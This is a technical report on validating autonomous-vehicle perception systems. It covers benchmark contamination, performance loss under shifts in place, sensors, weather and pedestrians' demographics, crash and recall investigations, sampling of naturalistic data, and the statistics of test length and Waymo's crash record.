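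KITTI's organisers keep the test labels secret and score submissions through their website, as *OCM3D* (2021) describes. This stops developers from training on the labels, but they can still use each score to decide how to change their models. Organisers can reduce this by limiting submissions or by replacing the test set with new recordings. An authority could also keep the images secret. No published study seems to have measured how much repeated tuning has inflated scores on driving benchmarks. Researchers could measure this by recording a new test set in the same way as the old one and comparing existing models' scores on both.

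Many developers start with a network pretrained on millions of web images, which may include test images or close matches to them. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of 161 million images built partly from "seed" datasets, including Cityscapes and street images from Mapillary. The curators either included a seed dataset directly or used it to find similar pictures among about 2 billion web images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the data behind DINOv2, a well-known pretrained network, as closely aligned with standard vision tests.

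The effect of this overlap on driving benchmarks seems to be unmeasured, so the overlap alone doesn't show that scores are inflated. A network that has processed a test image without its labels also has a smaller advantage than one trained on both. In medicine, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, 2026) describes a manual check of the 20 most suspicious images, which found similar scans of different patients and at most one possible copy. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that most existing automatic checks fail on models that handle both images and text. The safest test for a pretrained network uses recordings made after its training data were collected.

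Benchmarks that ask questions about driving scenes have a related problem, because models can learn patterns in the questions. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) cites a traffic-video benchmark on which models got 71% right without any images and 81% with 11 frames. Its remedy is to use different questions for training and testing.

### A checking procedure

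1. Write down the claim that the test should support, and choose the split from it.
2. Assign whole drives or areas to the training, validation and test sets before selecting frames. If drives cross between areas, cut them at the boundary, as Lilja and colleagues did with nuScenes.
3. Measure the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame, and report the share within 5 metres. Then use hashes to find near-identical images and embeddings to find similar scenes.
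4. Repeat these checks for the training data of every pretrained component. If those data are unavailable, say so in the safety case.
5. Train a second version without the test places, and compare both versions on the same scenes, which neither has trained on. Calculate the margin of error from whole drives rather than single frames.
6. Fix the test set and log every use of it. One interviewed engineer blamed leakage on constant re-splitting, which left no valid test data.

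Some faults leave recognisable signs:

| Sign | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly good results on conditions with little training data | Near-identical frames in both sets | Compare hashes and split by drive |
| A large drop in a new city but none on a new day | Memorised places, or unfamiliar roads | Compare results by distance from training drives |
| A drop on a new day in the same streets | Reliance on parked cars, weather or light | Compare days with similar weather |
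| A drop with another car on the same streets | Reliance on one car's sensor positions | Compare sensor positions and calibration |
| Accurate predictions of roads that no sensor can detect | Memorised maps | Retrain without that place |
| Much better results on validation than on a secret test | Repeated tuning, or a component trained on validation data | Check the log and the component's training data |
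| Good results with blank images | Clues in the questions or the car's own motion | Change the questions or remove the motion data |
| Better results on an old public test than on similar new recordings | Overuse or contaminated pretraining | Test a network with known training data |

A model's performance may drop in a new city because it had memorised places in its training data or because the road design is unfamiliar. Training a version on other streets in the new city can help distinguish these causes. If the cause is unfamiliar road design, the added data should remove most of the drop. If the cause is memorisation, this version will still do worse than one trained on the test streets.

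## How perception fares when places, weather and people differ from the data

A test on new streets covers only the weather, sensors and people in its recordings. Once deployed, a vehicle also encounters conditions missing from its training and test data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Researchers usually measure the effect by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. The two datasets tend to differ in country, sensors and labelling rules at the same time, so researchers can't tell from a low score alone which difference caused it.

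### Places

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar detector on each of five datasets and tested it on the others. A detected car counted only if its 3D box overlapped the labelled box by more than 70%. For clearly visible cars within 30 metres in Waymo Open, the detector's average precision was 85.3% when trained on Waymo Open but 11.9% when trained on KITTI.

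In most of the errors, the detectors found the car but drew a box of the wrong size. In tests on KITTI, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI once Wang and colleagues reduced the required overlap to 40%. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while America's was a Ford pickup of about 5 metres. Like a human annotator, the detector often has to estimate a car's length from its near side, and it bases the estimate on the cars in its training data.

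Wang and colleagues tried several corrections to the detector trained on KITTI:

| Correction | Average precision on Waymo Open |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2% |
| Resize the cars in the KITTI data, then retrain | 53.3% |
| Retrain with 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9% |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1% |
| Train on Waymo Open instead | 85.3% |

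The researchers resized the cars by stretching each labelled box, and the lidar points inside it, by the average size difference between the two datasets. This recovered 56% of the lost precision without using individual labelled scenes from the new place. Adding the difference to the detector's output worked badly because the detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat for the bigger cars, so the correction made them too big. Resizing helped less on nuScenes, where the score rose from 13.3% to 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for a detector trained on nuScenes. The study covered only cars, so it doesn't show whether pedestrians are as easy to find in a new country.

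Newer camera detectors lose a similar proportion. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) used video from a single front camera to test several, including the well-known StreamPETR and a method they designed for unfamiliar data.

| Test data | StreamPETR trained on nuScenes | MAGneT-3D trained on nuScenes | StreamPETR trained on the dataset tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (US, Singapore) | 26.5% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
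| Waymo Open (US) | 4.8% | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| Lyft (US) | 5.0% | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| ONCE (China) | 8.2% | 12.4% | not tested |

Geographic distance predicts these losses poorly. StreamPETR trained on Waymo Open scored 5.4% on the Chinese dataset ONCE but only 0.8% on Lyft's, which was recorded around Palo Alto, next to one of Waymo's recording areas in Mountain View. Differences in cameras probably matter more here than differences in country. Waymo's front camera has a 50-degree field of view, compared with 70 degrees for Lyft's and 90 for ONCE's.

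Broader training data seem to help a great deal. *WildDet3D* (2026) describes a detector trained on Omni3D, which combines KITTI and nuScenes with other data, including indoor scenes. On Argoverse 2, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 43.4%, against 14.8% for an earlier model. That comparison measures how far detectors have improved, but not how much better they would do if trained on Argoverse 2 itself. Argoverse 2 also covers US cities, and nuScenes already includes Boston, so this may be a limited test of unfamiliar places.

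*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the sensors the same by using only nuScenes. StreamPETR scored 10.2% in Boston when trained on the Singapore scenes and 16.5% when trained on both cities. The second version trained on more than twice as much data, including Boston streets, so the gap combines the effects of a new city, less data and possibly memorised places. Pretraining on artificial Boston-style images raised the Singapore version's score to 13.1%.

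There is much less evidence from outside Europe, North America and East Asia, and some of the clearest figures come from roadside cameras in Bengaluru, India. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that a detector trained on local images had an average precision of 67% on cars, buses and trucks, compared with 40% for one trained on COCO, a general photo collection. Some of this difference must come from the high camera position.

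Training data from the right country may not be enough either. In *BMD-45* (2026), the best detector trained on Indian dashcam images scored only 46% on images from Bengaluru's roadside cameras. *BMD-45* attributes this to the change in viewpoint. But viewpoint can't be the whole explanation, because detectors trained on TrafficCAM, which has roadside views of Indian streets, scored even lower, at 39%.

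Models that answer questions about driving scenes also perform worse in countries they were not trained on. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained one on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on samples from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and a group of other countries. The model's scene descriptions held up better than its predictions of driving decisions, which depend more on local traffic customs.

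A fair test of how place affects perception would use the same camera in each country. Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robusto-2* with dashcams in Lima and New York, but their test compares models with people at answering questions. There seems to be no equivalent test of object detection from vehicles in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. Some data from these regions does exist. For example, *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) lists two Bangladeshi datasets with more than 20,000 images each, but a developer would need to match their cameras and labels to those of an existing dataset before using them to isolate the effect of place.

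### Sensors

A carmaker may want to use one perception system in several models, whose cameras sit at different heights. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded every scene with two sets of cameras, one positioned as on an SUV and one as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras had the same lenses but were 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The traffic, weather and streets were also the same, so any loss in performance came from the camera positions.

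The table gives average precision on the subcompact's images. For the last column, a program redrew the SUV's training images from the subcompact's viewpoint.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on redrawn SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7% | 17.3% | 44.8% |
| DETR3D | 46.1% | 29.7% | 43.1% |
| PETR | 43.6% | 14.9% | 35.1% |
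| BEVDet | 41.9% | 29.4% | 29.5% |

Across all detectors and both directions, the average loss was 19.6 percentage points. BEVFormer, the most robust detector, starts from a fixed grid on the ground and uses the known camera positions to look up each grid point in the images. StreamPETR starts from a learned set of likely object positions and adjusts them, and Embacher and colleagues think that these adjustments overfit to one camera layout. Redrawing the images removed more than half of the average loss for the subcompact. The redrawing requires good three-dimensional labels, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on real recordings in bad weather.

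A different lens can impair detection more than a different camera height. In the tests by Kotb and colleagues, a later version of BEVFormer fell from 21.8% on nuScenes to 2.5% on Lyft's data. They also found that StreamPETR's detections mostly stayed within the angle covered by its training camera. After training on nuScenes, it detected objects across only 73 degrees on ONCE, where the labelled objects spanned 92. It could therefore miss a pedestrian who is clearly visible near the edge of the wider image.

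Lidar detectors have the same problem. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports severe performance losses when a detector trained on Argoverse 2 ran on nuScenes, whose lidar has different specifications. According to Wang and colleagues, a car in Waymo Open has about ten times as many lidar points as one in nuScenes. A developer who changes a vehicle's sensors therefore needs test recordings from the new setup, even if the vehicle will drive on the same streets.

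### Weather and light

Good results broken down by sensor are available for rain and night. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared three detectors in these conditions on nuScenes, whose training data include both.

| Sensors | Dry | Rain | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 32.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 13.5% |
| Lidar | 62.9% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 35.4% |
| Both | 68.2% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 42.8% |

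Rain made little difference to the cameras and slightly weakened the lidar, while all three detectors did far worse at night. The lidar detector's large drop is surprising because lidar supplies its own light. However, the night scenes in nuScenes all come from Singapore, and some object classes barely appear in them, which can lower the average even if darkness has no effect. The table is therefore weak evidence of how much darkness itself harms each sensor's performance, though it is good evidence that combining sensors helps.

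Fog and snow are harder to study because most well-known datasets contain little of either. Droplets and snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so the lidar records false points near the car and fewer points on objects farther away. Radar is less affected, and Liu and colleagues say thermal cameras, which form images from heat, can work in total darkness and fog. These two sensors should help most in bad weather, but developers have much less public data for them than for lidar. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 93 datasets include lidar, while only about 19 include radar and about 12 include thermal cameras, based on the survey's percentages.

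### People

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examines whether detectors find pedestrians with lighter and darker skin equally well. Annotators sorted pedestrians in the dashcam dataset BDD100K into two groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin type. Standard detectors trained on BDD100K or COCO scored roughly five percentage points lower on the darker-skinned group. The gap remained when the researchers excluded partly hidden people, and time of day didn't explain it.

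A larger study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. The detectors found adults about 20 percentage points more often than children, and light-skinned people 7.5 points more often than dark-skinned people. The skin-tone gap grew in dark and low-contrast images. The summary of a revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reports a gap of about 20 points for children but no longer includes an overall figure for skin tone.

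Researchers disagree about how much of these gaps comes from age or skin tone itself. The detector in the earlier example misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Suppose skin tone makes no difference to it, but 20% of the lighter-skinned people in the test set appear at night, compared with 40% of the darker-skinned people. The detector will then miss 8% of the lighter-skinned group and 11% of the darker-skinned group. Comparing the groups separately by day and by night would remove this gap. The comparison by Wilson and colleagues is a reasonable answer to the objection that lighting explains the difference, but brightness also varies within "day" and "night". Annotators can judge skin tone only for people who look fairly large in the image, so the results may not apply to distant pedestrians.

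Size is an obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and parked cars hide more of her body. If size is the cause, a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra images of children. The gap is equally dangerous whatever its cause, so a tester who adjusts for size should still report the unadjusted miss rate for children at each distance.

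Evidence on wheelchair users is much scarcer. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used simulated people with wheelchairs and canes because no large real dataset of such people existed. It found that the equipment made people harder to outline correctly, partly because a wheelchair hides some of the body. Simulation can reveal this weakness but can't measure how often perception systems miss real wheelchair users.

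Clothing can affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in three cars at night, using a dummy in dark, reflective or reflective-striped clothing. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while a Subaru Forester hit it once. Some of the systems failed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make road workers conspicuous to drivers. The test couldn't show whether the cause was missing training data, the camera's exposure or the rules that decide when to brake.

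### Crashes and recalls

Crash investigations are a useful check on these experiments, but they rarely examine training data. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path well. The system also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

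The board said the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. A shortage of training images of people pushing bicycles could explain the changing classifications, but the board did not find that it did.

Two current US investigations raise similar questions. One concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that it was reviewing six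 more. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

NHTSA describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the cameras can't see properly and to warn the driver. Sun glare, fog and dust had degraded the images. This would be a fault in the design of the monitoring system, and the published summaries don't attribute it to training data. Investigators are also examining Tesla's decision to start removing radar from its cars in 2021. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that NHTSA had demanded material about an internal Tesla document whose title roughly means "radar saves us", and that Tesla had until August 12 to reply. The document might show what Tesla's engineers knew about the limits of cameras, but it wouldn't by itself show what caused each crash.

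The other investigation concerns Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. That suggests the update was inadequate, but it may still have helped, because Waymo's cars may have met many more buses afterwards. The total number of incidents is withheld from the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

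NHTSA attributes the original problem to software and has not yet determined the cause of the later incidents. According to the recall, the cars slowed or stopped before passing the bus. They had presumably detected something in the road, so the fault could lie in recognising the stop signal, in the rules for when to proceed, or elsewhere. Nothing published so far establishes that the training data lacked school buses.

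### Noticing a shift in use

The cheapest way for a fleet operator to look for shifts before they cause a crash is to compute embeddings for a sample of each week's images and measure how far their distribution has moved from the test set's, using one of the distances described earlier. This requires no labels. It should reveal the first snowfall or a new camera lens, but it may miss changes that cover few pixels, such as a school bus's extended stop arm, and it can flag harmless ones, such as Christmas lights. A large distance shows that the images have changed, but not whether the detector now misses more people.

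The detector's own uncertainty is more closely related to errors. If its average confidence in its pedestrian detections falls after a launch in a new city, something may be wrong. But *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence became less reliable as test data differed more from the training data. Groups of separately trained networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty, remained the most reliable. Confidence scores also don't reveal objects that the detector never reports, such as those StreamPETR missed at the edge of a wide image.

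An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. One design learns how probable each kind of image is and flags the improbable ones, but it can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on small photos of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photos. Newer detectors avoid some of these failures, but researchers usually test them on unfamiliar objects chosen in advance, which may be easier to detect than those a fleet will encounter.

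Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those scenes and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of a million scenes, it flags 950 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A car can't stop for every alarm, but the operator can send some of the flagged scenes to annotators.

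Human labels give the most direct evidence of a change in the detector's miss rate, but they arrive late. The operator has people label a random sample of encounters without seeing the detector's output, then calculates the share it missed. If the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the operator needs about 800 independent encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each condition needs its own sample of that size, so a problem confined to wheelchair users at night could go unnoticed for a long time.

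Operators can also look for bad driving instead of bad detections. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a Waymo model, called a critic, that flags poor driving in the company's recordings and sends those cases back for training. This can catch mistakes in planning as well as perception. But if the critic relies on the car's own list of detected objects, it will usually overlook pedestrians the detector missed.

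Reports from outside the fleet don't depend on the car's sensors, so they can reveal errors that the company's own monitoring missed. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and those in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Such reports cover only events that people outside the company noticed, so their number can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur.

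## Collecting naturalistic test data and deciding how much is enough

To estimate how often a perception system fails in ordinary use, developers need naturalistic data, meaning recordings of ordinary, unstaged traffic. They also need to know how the recordings were selected so they can correct for selection bias. Researchers collect such data with private cars, cameras above or beside the road, and developers' test fleets. Each method produces a sample of ordinary driving that is biased in a different way.

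### Private cars

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers usually fit sensors to people's own cars, as unobtrusively as possible, and ask the owners to drive as they normally would. The 100-Car study, which Virginia Tech ran around Washington, DC, in the early 2000s, recorded about 2 million miles. SHRP 2, the largest American study, followed more than 3,000 drivers in six states from 2010 to 2013. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller study with far more detailed video analysis, covering 122 drivers, 29 cars and 511,638 miles.

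The drivers in these studies are volunteers. The 100-Car team recruited many people who were under 25 or drove a lot, to record more crashes. In the MIT study, 23 of the 29 cars were Teslas. A perception developer should worry most about where and when the volunteers drive. Commuters, for example, will record little city driving at three in the morning, when a robotaxi may be working.

The early studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes, which researchers found by searching the recordings for sudden braking. Fridman and colleagues object that this left most of the driving unanalysed. Searching for braking is also a problem for perception research because it will tend to miss pedestrians who are hard to see, since a driver who never notices a pedestrian doesn't brake. Researchers can go back to the full recordings of a naturalistic study, but some commercial dashcams save only the seconds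 around a trigger.

The cars in these studies had cameras, and some had radar, but none had the lidar of a robotaxi. Their recordings can help show how often a car meets a cyclist at night but can't test a detector that needs lidar.

### Drones and roadside cameras

Drivers rarely notice a drone hovering high above a motorway, so it has little effect on how they drive. It also films everyone who passes, not only volunteers. The best-known drone dataset, highD, has more than 110,000 vehicle trajectories from German motorways, according to Connected Automated Driving's catalogue *Datasets on automated driving* (2021). The research group that recorded highD later filmed junctions (inD), roundabouts (rounD) and motorway entries and exits (exiD).

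Drones fly best in dry, calm weather and daylight, so these datasets contain little data on driving in rain or at night. Each highD recording also covers only about 420 metres of road, which a car at 120 km/h crosses in 13 seconds. A fixed roadside camera can film all year, including at night and in storms, but only in one place.

Neither kind of camera records from a car's point of view, so the recordings are better suited to measuring traffic behavior, such as how often and how closely cars cut in. A drone above a test car can also provide better reference labels, because it may film a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the car's sensors.

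### Developers' fleets

A developer's test cars carry the sensors that the finished vehicle will use, so their recordings are the most direct test of its perception. But developers choose the routes and often which recordings to publish. The catalogue gives several examples, and the table adds the likely effect on frequencies.

| Dataset | How the developer chose recordings | Effect on frequencies |
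|---|---|---|
| Ford Multi-AV Seasonal | Repeated drives in Michigan, on a route averaging 66 km | Weather and seasons vary naturally, but the streets are much the same |
| Lyft Level 5 Prediction | 1,118 hours on one route | Many hours, few places |
| nuImages | 75% of labelled images chosen for harder classes, such as bicycles and animals | These classes look more common than they are |
| Waymo Open Motion | More than 100,000 segments with "interesting" interactions | Ordinary driving is too rare |

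Most test cars also have a safety driver, who takes over when something seems about to go wrong. The recording still shows whether the system had detected a pedestrian before the takeover, but not what the car would have done next, so developers simulate the rest of the encounter. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of perception errors, since it also depends on how cautious the safety drivers are.

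Other people may react to the test car itself. A pedestrian who expects a robotaxi to stop may step out in front of it sooner, and drivers may overtake a car that seems too cautious. These reactions belong in the data if the finished service will use the same conspicuous cars, but they distort it if the developer plans to sell the system in ordinary-looking private cars.

A developer can avoid many of these problems by choosing trips at random. For a planned robotaxi service, she could draw trips from a year of ride-hailing requests and have test cars drive them at the same times of day and year. She doesn't need to store all the data. If the cars save every minute with hard braking and a random 1% of other minutes, she can count each hard-braking minute once and each other saved minute 100 times, because she knows the probability that each was saved. This weighting can't correct for the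 earlier rule of keeping only frames with a detected person, because frames in which the detector missed everyone had no chance of being saved.

### Correcting the mix

A system's average miss rate depends on how often each condition occurs:

average miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ

where wᵢ is condition i's share of all encounters and mᵢ is the miss rate in that condition. A random sample of driving provides estimates of both. A collection of hand-picked scenes can at best provide the miss rates, so the developer has to get the shares from somewhere else.

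Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and night encounters make up 10% of the test set but 25% of those the vehicle will have on the road.

| | Miss rate | Share of test set | Share of driving | Weight of each test encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 90% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Night | 5% | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |

The raw miss rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.4%, and the corrected rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2.0%. The correction weights each encounter by its condition's share of driving divided by that condition's share of the test set, so each night encounter counts 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 times.

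Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters in a test set happen at night, but after weighting they account for more than half of the estimated misses. The 95% range for the corrected rate is about 1.6% to 2.4%. The developer could have got the same precision from about 5,400 encounters with the right mix. The shares used for weighting are also uncertain, and if night's true share is between 20% and 30%, the corrected rate could be between 1.8% and 2.2% even with perfectly measured miss rates.

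The calculation also assumes that night encounters in the test set resemble those on the road. If the developer recorded only on lit streets, the larger weight gives those streets more influence but still leaves out unlit ones.

No weight can repair a condition with no data. Suppose that 5% of encounters will happen in snow and the test set has none. The weight would be 5% divided by zero. If the miss rate in all other conditions is 2.0%, the overall rate is

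0.95 × 2.0% + 0.05 × m

where m is the unknown miss rate in snow. The result could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%. Even ten snowy encounters without a miss, which limit m to about 26%, would bring the upper end down to about 3.2%. Otherwise the developer must collect recordings in snow or exclude snow from the ODD.

### How many encounters are enough

The simplest test asks for a number of encounters without a single miss. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be at most 5% for a system that is only just bad enough to fail:

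(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It gives the earlier figure of 300 encounters for a 1% miss rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 encounters without a miss.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

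A longer test can still pass with some failures. The tester must set its length in advance, because extending a test until the result is good enough lowers the confidence below 95%.

| Failures | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 47,400 | 435 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 578 million |
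| 10 | 170,000 | 1.56 billion |

A good system can easily fail the version of the test that allows no misses. A system with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing should plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%, because the estimate would require about 96 deaths. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse.

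Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But most of this evidence comes from a commercial service, so it doesn't help a regulator deciding whether to allow such a service. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) still estimates that traditional methods could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to validate the full range of situations.

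Perception tests need much less driving because road users are far more common than crashes. On streets as busy as those in Waymo Open, a car would pass 30,000 pedestrians in about 8 hours and 30,000 cyclists in about 310 hours. But if it met one wheelchair user every 50 hours, it would need 1.5 million hours to meet 30,000. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take more than four years.

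### Frames are not independent encounters

The eight-hour figure for pedestrians is too low because the formula requires independent encounters, and people in the same crowd share the same light, street and background. Successive frames of one person are even less independent.

Suppose that a tester has 30,000 frames without a miss, but they show only 1,500 people, each tracked for 20 frames. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.8, the frames are worth

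30,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.8) = 30,000 / 16.2 ≈ 1,850

independent observations. The tester can therefore claim only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 620, not 1 in 10,000. For the original claim, she would need about 486,000 such frames, from 24,300 people.

She can't measure the correlation in a test without misses, because every result is the same. She has to take it from an earlier test or, more cautiously, use the number of people as the sample size. With 1,500 people, the limit is 1 in 500. That may still be too low if many of them come from the same drives. With 30 people per drive and a correlation of 0.05 between them, 1,500 people count as only about 610 independent people, and the limit rises to about 1 in 200.

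Counting people also requires a clear definition of a miss. A detector that loses a pedestrian for one frame in 20 may cause no danger, but one that first detects her when the car is too close to stop has failed, even if it detects her in every later frame. A sensible rule for braking would count an encounter as a miss if the system had not reliably detected the person by the last moment the car could still stop in time.

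### Checking whether a road test is representative

A road test can be long enough and still have the wrong mix of conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Langner and colleagues that measures the statistical distance between the conditions recorded in an open-road test and reference figures for the ODD. The framework mentioned earlier, from *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein, 2022), takes such figures from weather services and similar sources.

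Hiller (2024) notes in the dissertation *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data* that researchers often treat interactions between road users as the most relevant part of a test. As vehicles mature, the road and weather also matter more, and how to balance all these influences remains an open question. This balance is especially important for perception, because two recordings of a car cutting in may be nearly identical to a planner, while low sun makes one much harder for a camera.

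These comparisons are most useful while the test is still running. A developer who finds after two months that she has too little data from rainy nights can schedule more drives in those conditions, then weight the results to correct for the extra sampling. If she checks only at the end, she may have to wait another season to collect the missing data.

Adding more cars won't always make an estimate more precise. Suppose a fleet tests in one city for 100 days and it rains on 30 of them. If each day's weather is independent of the other days', the 95% range for the long-run share of rainy days is about 21% to 39%. The range is the same for one car as for 1,000 cars, because they all drive through the same 100 days of weather. Wet days tend to cluster, so the actual range should be wider.

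### The crash record of a driverless fleet

A deployed fleet provides the most natural data because its cars are doing the job they were built to do. Waymo publishes the largest such record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

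| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are probably the most relevant to perception. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. For cyclists, the figures were 9 and 65.

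The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, much as a developer would reweight a test set. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of human crashes that drivers don't report, but doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which may therefore be too low.

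Waymo can't weight the benchmark by time of day because its source for human mileage has only annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison may favor either the robotaxis or the human drivers, depending on when the robotaxis drive. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it the right standard for measuring the effect on today's roads, but a benchmark based only on careful, sober drivers would be harder to beat.

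Waymo had only about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

Empty cars are another possible source of bias. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in the state carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and empty cars also can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries.

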